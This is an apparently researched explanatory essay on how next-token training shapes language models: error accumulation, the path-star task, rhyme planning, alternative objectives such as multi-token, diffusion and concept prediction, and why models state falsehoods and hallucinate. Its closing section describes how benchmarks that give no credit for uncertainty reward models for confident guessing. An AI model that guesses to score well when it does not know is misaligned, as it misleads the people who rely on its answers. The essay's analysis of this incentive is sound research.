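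None of these rules corrects what the model has learned. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on a version of the path-finding task whose examples also explored wrong routes. Random sampling let the model escape its loops, but it took 67 steps on average, while a perfect model would take 25. Temperature may also fail to restore variety after post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports gaps of more than 14 nats between the scores of the two likeliest tokens. Evening out such a gap would take a temperature of about 17, but the services that sell access to models allow at most 2.

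### A repair to the objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training loss instead. Their method adds a penalty for giving probability to certain unwanted tokens:

loss = −ln p(actual next token) − α × (sum of ln(1 − p(c)) over the unwanted tokens c)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the context, apart from the correct next token. When α is 1, the penalty is 0.11 nats for an unwanted token that the model gives a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 nats for one it gives 0.9. A second version has the model write continuations during training and penalises tokens that belong to repeated phrases. Neither version needs human labels, because a program can find the repetitions.

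Welleck and colleagues tested the method on a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. With beam search, 52.3 percent of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's continuations were repeats. Using both versions of the penalty cut this to 1.3 percent, close to the 0.6 percent in human-written text. Perplexity rose only from 25.64 to 26.72, so two models with nearly the same loss can produce very different text. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the new model's text in 82 percent of comparisons. They preferred it in 59 percent of comparisons against the ordinary model with top-p sampling, which wasn't statistically significant, though a smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 83 percent.

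*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the first version of the penalty can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. This can happen because, under Welleck and colleagues' gradient, training raises the score of every other token, whether or not it makes sense, when α is 1 and a single unwanted token has a probability above 0.5. The second version works better but loses some of the efficiency of teacher forcing, because the model has to generate text one token at a time during training.

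## What does learning one token at a time miss, and do other label-free objectives recover it?

Next-token training can fail to teach a model to make an early choice that depends on something much later in the text. Many critics raise a different problem. They argue that small errors must pile up as the text gets longer, because a model that was always given real text to continue in training has to continue its own text when it writes. That argument is weaker than it looks, and the evidence for it is not as good.

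### Do small errors pile up?

Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1 percent of the time. The chance that 100 tokens are all correct is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 percent. For 200 tokens it is 13 percent, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites versions of this argument from as early as 2006, and a recent one by the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

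The calculation counts a text as wrong if it differs anywhere from a single correct answer. That suits a long sum, where one wrong digit makes the result wrong, but not a letter or a story, which can have many acceptable versions.

It also assumes the same risk at every token, whereas real errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors in nine texts out of ten and gets 10 percent of tokens wrong in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but about 90 percent of its 100-token texts are entirely correct. Concentrating errors on a few tokens in every text makes entirely correct texts rarer instead. If 98 tokens are always right and the other two each have an independent 50 percent chance of being wrong, the average is again 1 percent, but only 25 percent of texts are entirely correct, and if the model always gets one particular token wrong, none are.

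Finally, the calculation assumes that errors are never corrected. If the model, or a program that checks its output, finds and corrects nine errors in ten, the lasting error rate falls to 0.1 percent and the chance of a correct 100-token text rises to 90 percent. A reasoning model can try a wrong factor of 8,051 and still reach the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly argue that a program could detect an error, go back and try something else, as long as the model had learned to predict accurately.

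They also measured how fast errors accumulate in a small transformer that had learned to follow a path through a network of numbered points. Once it had the correct first step, its accuracy barely fell even on paths of 40 points. The chance of a perfect path shrank exponentially with length, but only slowly because the error rate was so low.

### Mistakes the model never trained on

A wrong token can also make the next mistake more likely, because the context may then be unlike anything in the training text. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training and generation. Self-driving cars trained to imitate people have had the same problem. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to steer back.

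Whether this makes errors grow with length depends on whether the network can represent the source of the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases, measuring error by the Hellinger distance between the model's probabilities for whole texts and the true ones. If that distance is 0.01, the model's share of good texts is at most one percentage point below the source's, under any definition of "good".

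Suppose first that one of the predictors the network can represent is exactly right. If training finds the predictor with the highest likelihood, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

distance² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

M is the number of predictors the network can represent and n is the number of training texts. The length of the texts doesn't appear, so with enough training texts the error becomes small even when the texts are long.

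The guarantee can fail if none of the predictors is exactly right, for instance when the source depends on the whole text so far but the model uses only the last few words. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the best available predictor has a squared distance of ε², but next-token training picks one whose squared distance is at least proportional to ε² times the length of the text. If ε² is 0.0001 and the text has 1,000 tokens, that product is 0.1, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.32, compared with 0.01 for the best predictor.

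Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. A different method avoids it in theory but takes far too much computation.

Real networks almost certainly can't represent the source of web text exactly, so the unfavourable case applies to them. But that case describes the worst source someone could construct rather than typical text. The bound also starts from ε² and grows with length, so if a model's best available predictor has a tenth of the squared error, the model can generate texts about ten times as long before the bound reaches the same level.

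### A task with one hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main experiment is about a failure that happens at the very first step. They drew a network shaped like a star, with several paths leading out from one central point. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. A small example might look like this:

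- Connections: 9→40, 7→31, 64→9, 31→52, 7→64, 52→18
- Start: 7. Goal: 40.
- Correct answer: 7, 64, 9, 40

The easy way to solve it is to work backwards. Only 9 leads to 40, only 64 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 64. The model has to write the answer forwards, however, and during training each earlier part of the answer is already in its context:

| Number to predict | Answer so far | How to find it |
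|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | Trace the path back from 40, since 7 leads to both 31 and 64 |
| 9 | 7, 64 | Look up where 64 leads |
| 40 | 7, 64, 9 | Look up where 9 leads |

The model can predict every number after the first choice with a simple lookup, so it learns to do that quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, only the first choice can train it to trace the path backwards.

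The model learns very little from that single choice, because gradient descent works by small improvements and a partly correct method brings none. If the model has to combine five operations, with ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations. A combination with four correct operations still ends up at the wrong point, so its first step is no better than a guess.

The experiment used 200,000 training examples for each type of star, with points numbered from 0 to 99. It tested a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a network of a different design. The test stars had the same shape as the training stars, with new numbers. These are GPT-2 Large's results, as percentages of paths that were entirely correct:

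| Paths in the star | Points per path | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Answer hidden during training | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than choosing a path at random. It had fitted its training examples perfectly, so it must have memorised their first steps. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the model nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. (The exception was the star with 20 paths, which the models struggled to learn at all.)

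This failure barely raises the average loss. On a star with two paths of 20 points, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest has a loss of 0.69 nats on one token and almost none on the other 18. Its loss averages 0.04 nats per token, even though it gets half of the answers wrong.

Writing the answer backwards fixes the problem because every step becomes a lookup. Another remedy keeps the order but replaces the earlier parts of the answer with a meaningless token during training, so the model has to predict the whole path from the list of connections. GPT-2 Large then learned the later points first and worked back towards the start, without being told to. But training this way is much harder. It failed on the larger stars, and the small transformer learned only the simplest one. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that the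 method didn't work consistently.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same difficulty. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. A writer would decide on the secret before writing the betrayal. A model in training can predict the explanation from the betrayal that precedes it, so it might never learn to plan a twist. They didn't test this idea or try very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that a transformer can represent a solution to the star task, but calls it an open question whether ordinary training can find one.

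### What a low enough loss guarantees

In principle, predicting one token at a time loses nothing. If a model gives every next token its true probability, then by the chain rule it also gives every whole text its true probability. Such a model would give 64 a probability of 1 in the example above. Researchers disagree about whether a real network can compute those probabilities and whether training can produce one that does.

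Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that a low enough loss on single tokens also makes longer passages realistic. Their test is a program that reads a real opening followed by *k* more tokens, either real or generated, and answers yes or no. For example, it might check whether the brackets match or a calculation is correct. The test detects the model if its average answer differs between real and generated continuations.

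The proof turns any successful test into a way of improving the model. Suppose a test objects to generated continuations more often than to real ones, by a margin *a*. Making the continuations it objects to less probable, by the right amount, lowers the loss by at least:

a<sup>2</sup> / 4k nats per token

If no model of about the same size has a noticeably lower loss, no such test can exist. The developer can use this without knowing which tests exist, by training a model, then a slightly larger one, and stopping if the loss has barely fallen. Two sizes are enough with a probability of at least 90 percent.

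Cao and Vempala prove the result for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, not for transformers. The tests must also be recurrent networks of limited size and running time. Each test starts from real text, so the guarantee covers only the first *k* tokens the model generates. The model's size needs to grow only moderately with *k*, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially.

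Some of that running time may be unavoidable. A short program can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but to pass this test, a model has to find the factors, as with 8,051 on the worksheet.

The most important condition is that training must reach the lowest loss for a given size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. It must also be very precise, because for a window of 100 tokens and a margin of 10 percentage points, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.000025 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of the random variation between training runs was 800 times as large.

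The star task is therefore consistent with the theorem. A simple test of whether a path ends at the goal would detect a model that guesses. By the theorem's reasoning, a predictor with a lower loss must exist, but GPT-2 Large's training didn't find it.

### Preparing a rhyme

Next-token training can still teach a model to prepare for later words. In a transformer, later positions use information from earlier ones, so correcting a badly predicted word also changes the calculations at earlier positions. If working out a rhyme at the start of a line helps predict the words that follow, training can reinforce it.

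Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance, using a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "starving rabbit", and the researchers found internal signals for "rabbit" before that line began. Weakening those signals changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit" instead. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

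The researchers then strengthened the signal for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the line ended with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, the model wrote about a "meadow's verdant green". The signal affected the whole line, since "green" would not have fitted the original line.

The evidence from smaller open models is less clear. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It looks for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, and for words in the second line that lead towards it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the rhyme signals in Qwen3 models. This changed the rhyme in the models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the evidence that the planned word shaped the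 rest of the line was weak.

*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) cites evidence that a simple probe can read later tokens from a model's internal state at an earlier token, but the model may not use that information to plan. After a line ending in "fright", a probe might predict "night" just because the two words are often rhymed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore applies a stricter test by replacing the internal state with one from a poem with a different rhyme and checking whether the ending changes. Anthropic's experiments meet a similar standard, but they concern a post-trained assistant, so they can't show how much of the planning came from pretraining.

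### Predicting something else

Researchers have tried several other training tasks that take their answers from the text itself. These are the approximate numbers of answers that each gets from one pass over 1,000 tokens:

| Task | What the model predicts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Each token, from the tokens before it | 1,000 |
| Masked | Hidden tokens, from the text on both sides | 150 |
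| Multi-token | The next four tokens at every position | 4,000 |
| Text diffusion | Hidden tokens, with a different share hidden each time | 500 on average |
| Next-concept | Each next token, and a summary of the next four | 1,000 tokens and 250 summaries |

Multi-token prediction uses each token as a target four times, but the extra targets don't necessarily add information. A token four places ahead is usually much harder to predict than the next one.

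**Masked prediction** hides some of the tokens, about 15 percent in BERT's training, and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides. The text after a gap can make it much easier to fill. If "8,051" is hidden in "8,051 = 83 × 97", the model can multiply to find it. But each pass trains the model to predict only the small share of tokens that are hidden, and filling isolated gaps doesn't directly give a probability for a whole text or a way to write one.

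**Multi-token prediction** adds output layers to a shared network so that it predicts several upcoming tokens at once. After "So long and", four layers would predict "thanks", "for", "all" and "the". *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) compared this with next-token prediction in models of equal size trained on code. Small models did worse with multi-token prediction, but at 13 billion parameters the multi-token model solved 12 percent more problems on one programming test and 17 percent more on another. In models trained on ordinary text, predicting two tokens made no difference on multiple-choice questions, and predicting four slightly lowered scores. On school mathematics, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion training tokens but hurt after 500 billion.

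Later comparisons also conflict. *KORMo* (2025), which trained small models on 60 billion tokens, found next-token prediction clearly better than multi-token prediction on several tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction improved its much larger model, especially on reasoning.

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* offers an explanation for the uneven results. Suppose the layer that predicts two tokens ahead gives three possible tokens the probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). One step later, the ordinary next-token layer gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the second token occurs. The correction to the first layer's scores splits exactly into two parts:

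(0.4, −0.6, 0.2) = (−0.1, 0.1, 0) + (0.5, −0.7, 0.2)

The first part moves the early prediction towards the later, better-informed one. The second part is the later prediction's own error, much of which is chance, since only one of several plausible tokens can occur. In the paper's experiments, this noisy part made up about 80 percent of the correction that reached the shared network. A modified method, Soft-MTP, removes it there. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the results were:

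| | Next-token | Multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks (%) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| Programming problems solved within 64 attempts, after training on code (%) | 39.0 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| Billions of operations per training token | 8.16 | 10.28 | 10.28 |

The plain next-token model predicts the web text best, but the other two models write better code. However, they used 26 percent more computation, and a next-token model would also have improved with that much more training on additional text.

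DeepSeek, Kimi and several other developers now use multi-token prediction, partly because it speeds up generation. The extra layers predict several tokens ahead, the ordinary next-token layer checks them all in one pass, and the program keeps the tokens that come before the first rejected one. Gloeckle and colleagues' model generated code three times as fast this way.

Predicting several tokens doesn't remove exposure bias, because each new group of tokens still follows the model's own output. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also trained models with parts of the context hidden, to try to make them less sensitive to errors. This raised average scores by at most 2.46 points over ordinary multi-token prediction.

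**Text diffusion** trains a model to fill in passages with anything from a few tokens to nearly all of them hidden. To generate text, the model starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in, often several tokens at a time. It can fill in the easiest tokens first, so on the star task it could in principle begin at the goal. The usual training loss is an upper limit on the true loss of the text, because it averages over random orders. Developers use a better order when they generate text.

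That difference has made diffusion look worse than it is. An earlier study had found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computation as a next-token model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this:

| Method | Computation compared with next-token prediction |
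|---|---|
| Whole passage, usual upper limit on the loss | 17.8 times |
| Same models, exact loss for the order used in generation | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, more efficient network | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The block methods generate blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. Much of the improvement therefore comes from moving back towards next-token prediction, which amounts to using blocks of one token. Smaller blocks also lose some of diffusion's speed, its main advantage. Open diffusion models generate about 2.5 times as fast as comparable next-token models, and one commercial developer reports up to ten times.

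The comparison stops at about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 1/20,000 of what the largest K2-Horizon model used. It also assumes plenty of text. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that when text is scarce, diffusion that replaces tokens with random ones works better than diffusion that hides them, and suggests that the random-replacement kind might eventually overtake next-token prediction. That is a long extrapolation, because the paper's scaling laws came from models with at most 570 million parameters.

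**Next-concept prediction** gives the model a unit larger than a token to predict. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song et al., February 2026) introduced the method. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, September 2026) described a version with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens.

The first half of the network turns each token into a list of numbers, and the model averages these lists over every four consecutive tokens to form a "concept". A separate module predicts the next concept by combining entries from 32 learned tables, and the second half of the network uses that prediction to help predict the next tokens. Training adds the concept module's error to the usual next-token loss. No person chooses the concepts, and a concept can begin in the middle of a phrase.

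The new model needed only 51.3 percent as many tokens to match the final loss of OLMo 3 7B, the ordinary model it was based on. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher after the first stage of training. The lead shrank to 0.59 points after the second stage, and the new model fell slightly behind on code. The comparison favours the new model because it has more parameters. In a shorter test against an ordinary model of equal size, it reached nearly the same loss with 85 percent of the computation. Some of that reduction comes from the new network design, which lowered the loss even without the concept-prediction objective.

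Other researchers use "concept" to mean a group of words that could replace each other. In "this sticker can be placed here", the word "put" would do as well as "placed", but the ordinary loss lowers its probability. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) trains models to predict such groups. These models agreed better with people's judgements of similarity, but their overall perplexity was slightly higher. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) shares the reward among different wordings in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and reports better results on knowledge and sentiment tasks. With enough text, a model trained on next tokens also learns that both words are plausible, because different writers choose different ones, so grouping words may help most where examples are few.

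Next-token prediction remains the default largely because it gives an exact loss for every token in a single efficient pass, and developers can use the same calculation to generate text. They can adopt multi-token or next-concept prediction without giving it up, because both add to it. The training text can also supply the missing steps without a change to the objective. If the text for the star task first wrote the path backwards from the goal and then gave the answer, every token would again be a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that written-out reasoning can get around the failure, but the right intermediate steps are much less clear for a story with a twist.

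## Why does an accurate predictor still say false or unhelpful things?

A model can predict text very well and still give false answers, because the loss measures how well its probabilities fit what people write. People write things that aren't true. They also write with knowledge and aims they don't state, and they mention many facts only once or not at all. Better prediction corrects some of the resulting errors but makes others more likely.

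### Popular mistakes

When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643. A better predictor would get this right more often, because most worked multiplications in the training text are correct. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) contrast this kind of error with the imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high likelihood on the training text. They asked GPT-3 models of several sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", one with 6.7 billion parameters said it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest, with 175 billion, said you would have seven years of bad luck.

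TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on subjects from health to conspiracy theories that some people would answer wrongly. The best model in the original test, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, avoided false statements on 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

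Part of this trend could come from the scoring, since "I don't know" and true but irrelevant replies counted as truthful, and small models gave more of them. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where saying little wasn't an option. The choice of questions could also have contributed, because Lin and colleagues wrote many of them by trial and error on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. That would lower GPT-3's score, but it doesn't explain why GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend. Larger models also did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so imitation of misconceptions was probably the main cause.

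The trend didn't continue. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *GPT-4 Release*, describes GPT-4's base model as slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, with large improvements after post-training. FutureAGI's *What Is TruthfulQA?* reports that the leading models of 2026 score above 85 percent on a multiple-choice version. These scores probably overstate how truthful the models are. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the questions have leaked into training data, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove superficial features that give away the right answer in such tests.

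### One wrong digit in 200 tokens

The loss also takes no account of how much a mistake matters. Suppose a 200-token answer about a medicine includes the dose, and the model's probability for the crucial digit falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The average loss rises by:

(ln 0.9 − ln 0.5) / 200 = 0.588 / 200 = 0.003 nats

With random sampling, the reader now gets a wrong dose half the time instead of one time in ten. The loss would rise by the same amount if the model became equally unsure whether the writer would use "big" or "large". An improvement of 0.003 nats on each of the other 199 tokens would cancel the rise.

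A developer could multiply the loss on the digit, and therefore its gradient, by 50. This helps if the context already determines the digit but the model hasn't learned to use that context, for instance when the leaflet gave the dose two pages earlier. If the training text gives the wrong dose, the extra weight makes the model fit the wrong dose more closely.

Weights can also distort the probabilities. If the weight depends only on the context, the true probabilities still give the lowest loss, because the weight multiplies the loss of every possible next token equally. If the weight depends on which token occurs, the lowest loss comes from different probabilities:

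q<sub>v</sub> = w<sub>v</sub>p<sub>v</sub> / Σ w<sub>u</sub>p<sub>u</sub>

Here p<sub>v</sub> is the true probability of token v, w<sub>v</sub> is its weight, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the dose in leaflets for a drug is "two tablets" 90 percent of the time and "ten tablets", for a rare condition, the other 10 percent. A developer who worries about overdoses multiplies the loss on "ten" by nine. The best prediction is now 0.5 for each, so the model generates "ten tablets" five times as often as before.

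Someone also has to decide which tokens matter, and a program can't determine that from the text. Getting the same digit wrong may be trivial in a school exercise but dangerous on a hospital ward.

### What the writer could see

A doctor who writes "we have reduced the dose to" has seen the blood test, but a model predicting the next token may have only the letter. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, a companion to the paper *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, separates three sets of probabilities:

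- those given both the text and the writer's circumstances
- those given the text alone, which average over all the circumstances that could have produced it
- those of the trained model

At best, training makes the model match the probabilities of the next token given the text alone. Those probabilities are a good guide to the writer's situation only if the text reveals everything about that situation that affects the next token.

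Corielli shows the difference with texts made of zeros and ones. The digits in each text either alternate or come from tosses of a fair coin, and the predictor is given only the digits, not the rule. Suppose the text so far is 0, 1, 0, 1, and a perfect predictor gives the alternating rule a probability of 0.8. Its probability that the next digit is 0 is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If the digits come from a coin, the right probability is 0.5, and further training on such texts would not correct the predictor's 0.9.

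This predictor isn't overconfident on average. In 80 percent of such cases the next digit does follow the alternating rule, so a probability of 0.9 is too low. The predictor is overconfident only in the other 20 percent, where the text is misleading, and it has no way to distinguish the two kinds of case.

Raising the temperature doesn't supply the missing information. At a temperature of 2, the 0.9 becomes 0.75, which is closer to the coin's true probability. But if the digits alternate, the model now writes the wrong one 25 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

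Evidence from outside the text can help if it is reliable enough. Suppose a search tool reports that the coin is in use:

| Reliability of the tool | Probability of the alternating rule | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

The tool's report makes the coin the more likely explanation only if the tool is more than 80 percent reliable, because the wrong rule had an 80 percent probability based on the text. The model must also have learned to treat the tool's reports as evidence, which Corielli lists as a separate requirement.

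Hidden circumstances include what the writer wants, which is why GPT-3 could continue the request about the moon landing as a list of exercises.

### A model's own output as evidence

Hidden circumstances cause a further problem when the model generates text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that a prize always follows opening a box, which is correct for the expert.

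Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the prize, so it picks each box with probability 0.5. Once "opens box 1" is in the context, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model's choice is no evidence at all, but in the context the two look the same. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, written "do", which leaves the probabilities of the hidden circumstances as they were:

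P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If a model imitating the expert happens to pull arm 3 twice, and counts its own pulls as the expert's, it gives arm 3 a 90 percent chance of being the best before it considers any winnings. This model settled on a bad arm in two of the three runs they printed. When the model treated its pulls as interventions instead, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

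The same thing can happen in text, because people who name the author of an anonymous work usually have a reason to. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model writes that Maxwell is the author, then makes its next prediction from a context that includes this claim.

Unlike exposure bias, self-delusion would affect even a perfect predictor, and it can happen in a context that looks ordinary. According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is small when the rest of the context is informative about the hidden circumstances. For example, a model with the title page in its context doesn't need to guess who the author is. They could train a model to discount its own choices by having an expert show, after each choice, what the expert would have done. Recorded text can't supply these corrections because it contains only what followed the expert's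 choices.

### From recognising true statements to writing them

Some facts can't be worked out from anything else in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in autumn, when Kalai was born. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

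Kalai and colleagues explain them by comparing generation with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task is half valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half wrong ones, drawn at random from all E possible wrong statements. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that:

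error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match how often things happen. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the source.

The proof considers the two possible mistakes on the test separately:

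1. **The model accepts a wrong statement.** It gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so it generates them at least as often as they turn up in a random draw of wrong statements.
2. **The model rejects a valid statement.** Suppose 30 percent of the source's statements are ones the model rejects. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30 percent of its probability to rejected statements. Each valid one among them gets at most 1/E, so together they get at most V/E, and the rest must go to wrong statements.

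The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. Ignoring leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is correct to reject the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, so its error rate on the test is one half. The formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7 percent. When the model generates a date, its error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

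A model can also fail the test for other reasons. An n-gram model that uses only the previous two words can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time on such sentences. DeepSeek-V3, whose tokens hide the individual letters, answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the answer right by first spelling out the word.

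### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model's error rate to be roughly at least the singleton rate, which is the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two town councillors. Two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. Alan Turing's method uses this rate to estimate that about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would be about people who haven't appeared yet. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays of people missing from its training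 text, and it can only guess their dates.

The model may have memorised the two councillors' birthdays, so its errors may be about other people. The number of facts that appear only once in the training data matters because it indicates how many others are missing.

The exact bound is weaker than the rule of thumb. With a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

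Here s is the singleton rate, E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with s = 0.2 and a perfectly calibrated model, the error rate is at least 7.7 percent with a million examples and at least 18 percent with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s, so the bound can't be much higher.

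The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact is random and has only one possible wording, and that users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. The first assumption favours the model, since errors in real text would lead to more mistakes. The last matters a great deal in practice, because people who ask only about Einstein will see few mistakes, while a genealogist will see many more than the singleton rate suggests.

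The definition of an error has also drawn criticism. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version defines a fact as a statement that the source could have produced. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it stated something true that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper starts from a set of valid statements instead, but it still counts a wrong dose and a wrong middle initial as equally bad. It also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the model can't see, such as a question about phones from someone who means landlines.

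### Are base models calibrated?

A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. One that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that answers only the questions it can look up in a reliable database. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But questions in text are seldom answered with "I don't know", so a base model that always gave that reply would have a very high loss.

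Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the statements a model accepts get 70 percent of its probability but make up only 60 percent of the text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so training isn't finished until the two figures agree. This is a weak form of calibration, because even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

The best-known measurement of calibration comes from GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the base model gave to each answer closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Choosing among four answers is much easier than producing a date, so this doesn't show that base models are calibrated on open questions.

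A model can also be well calibrated about text but badly calibrated about the truth. If 80 percent of the pages that mention broken mirrors predict bad luck, a model that gives bad luck a probability of 0.8 is well calibrated about the pages and badly wrong about mirrors. Kalai and colleagues' proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, so the two kinds of calibration coincide. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them, with one term for samples that fail to match a given set of probabilities and another for confidence that doesn't reflect correctness.

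### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave only some. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores highest will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

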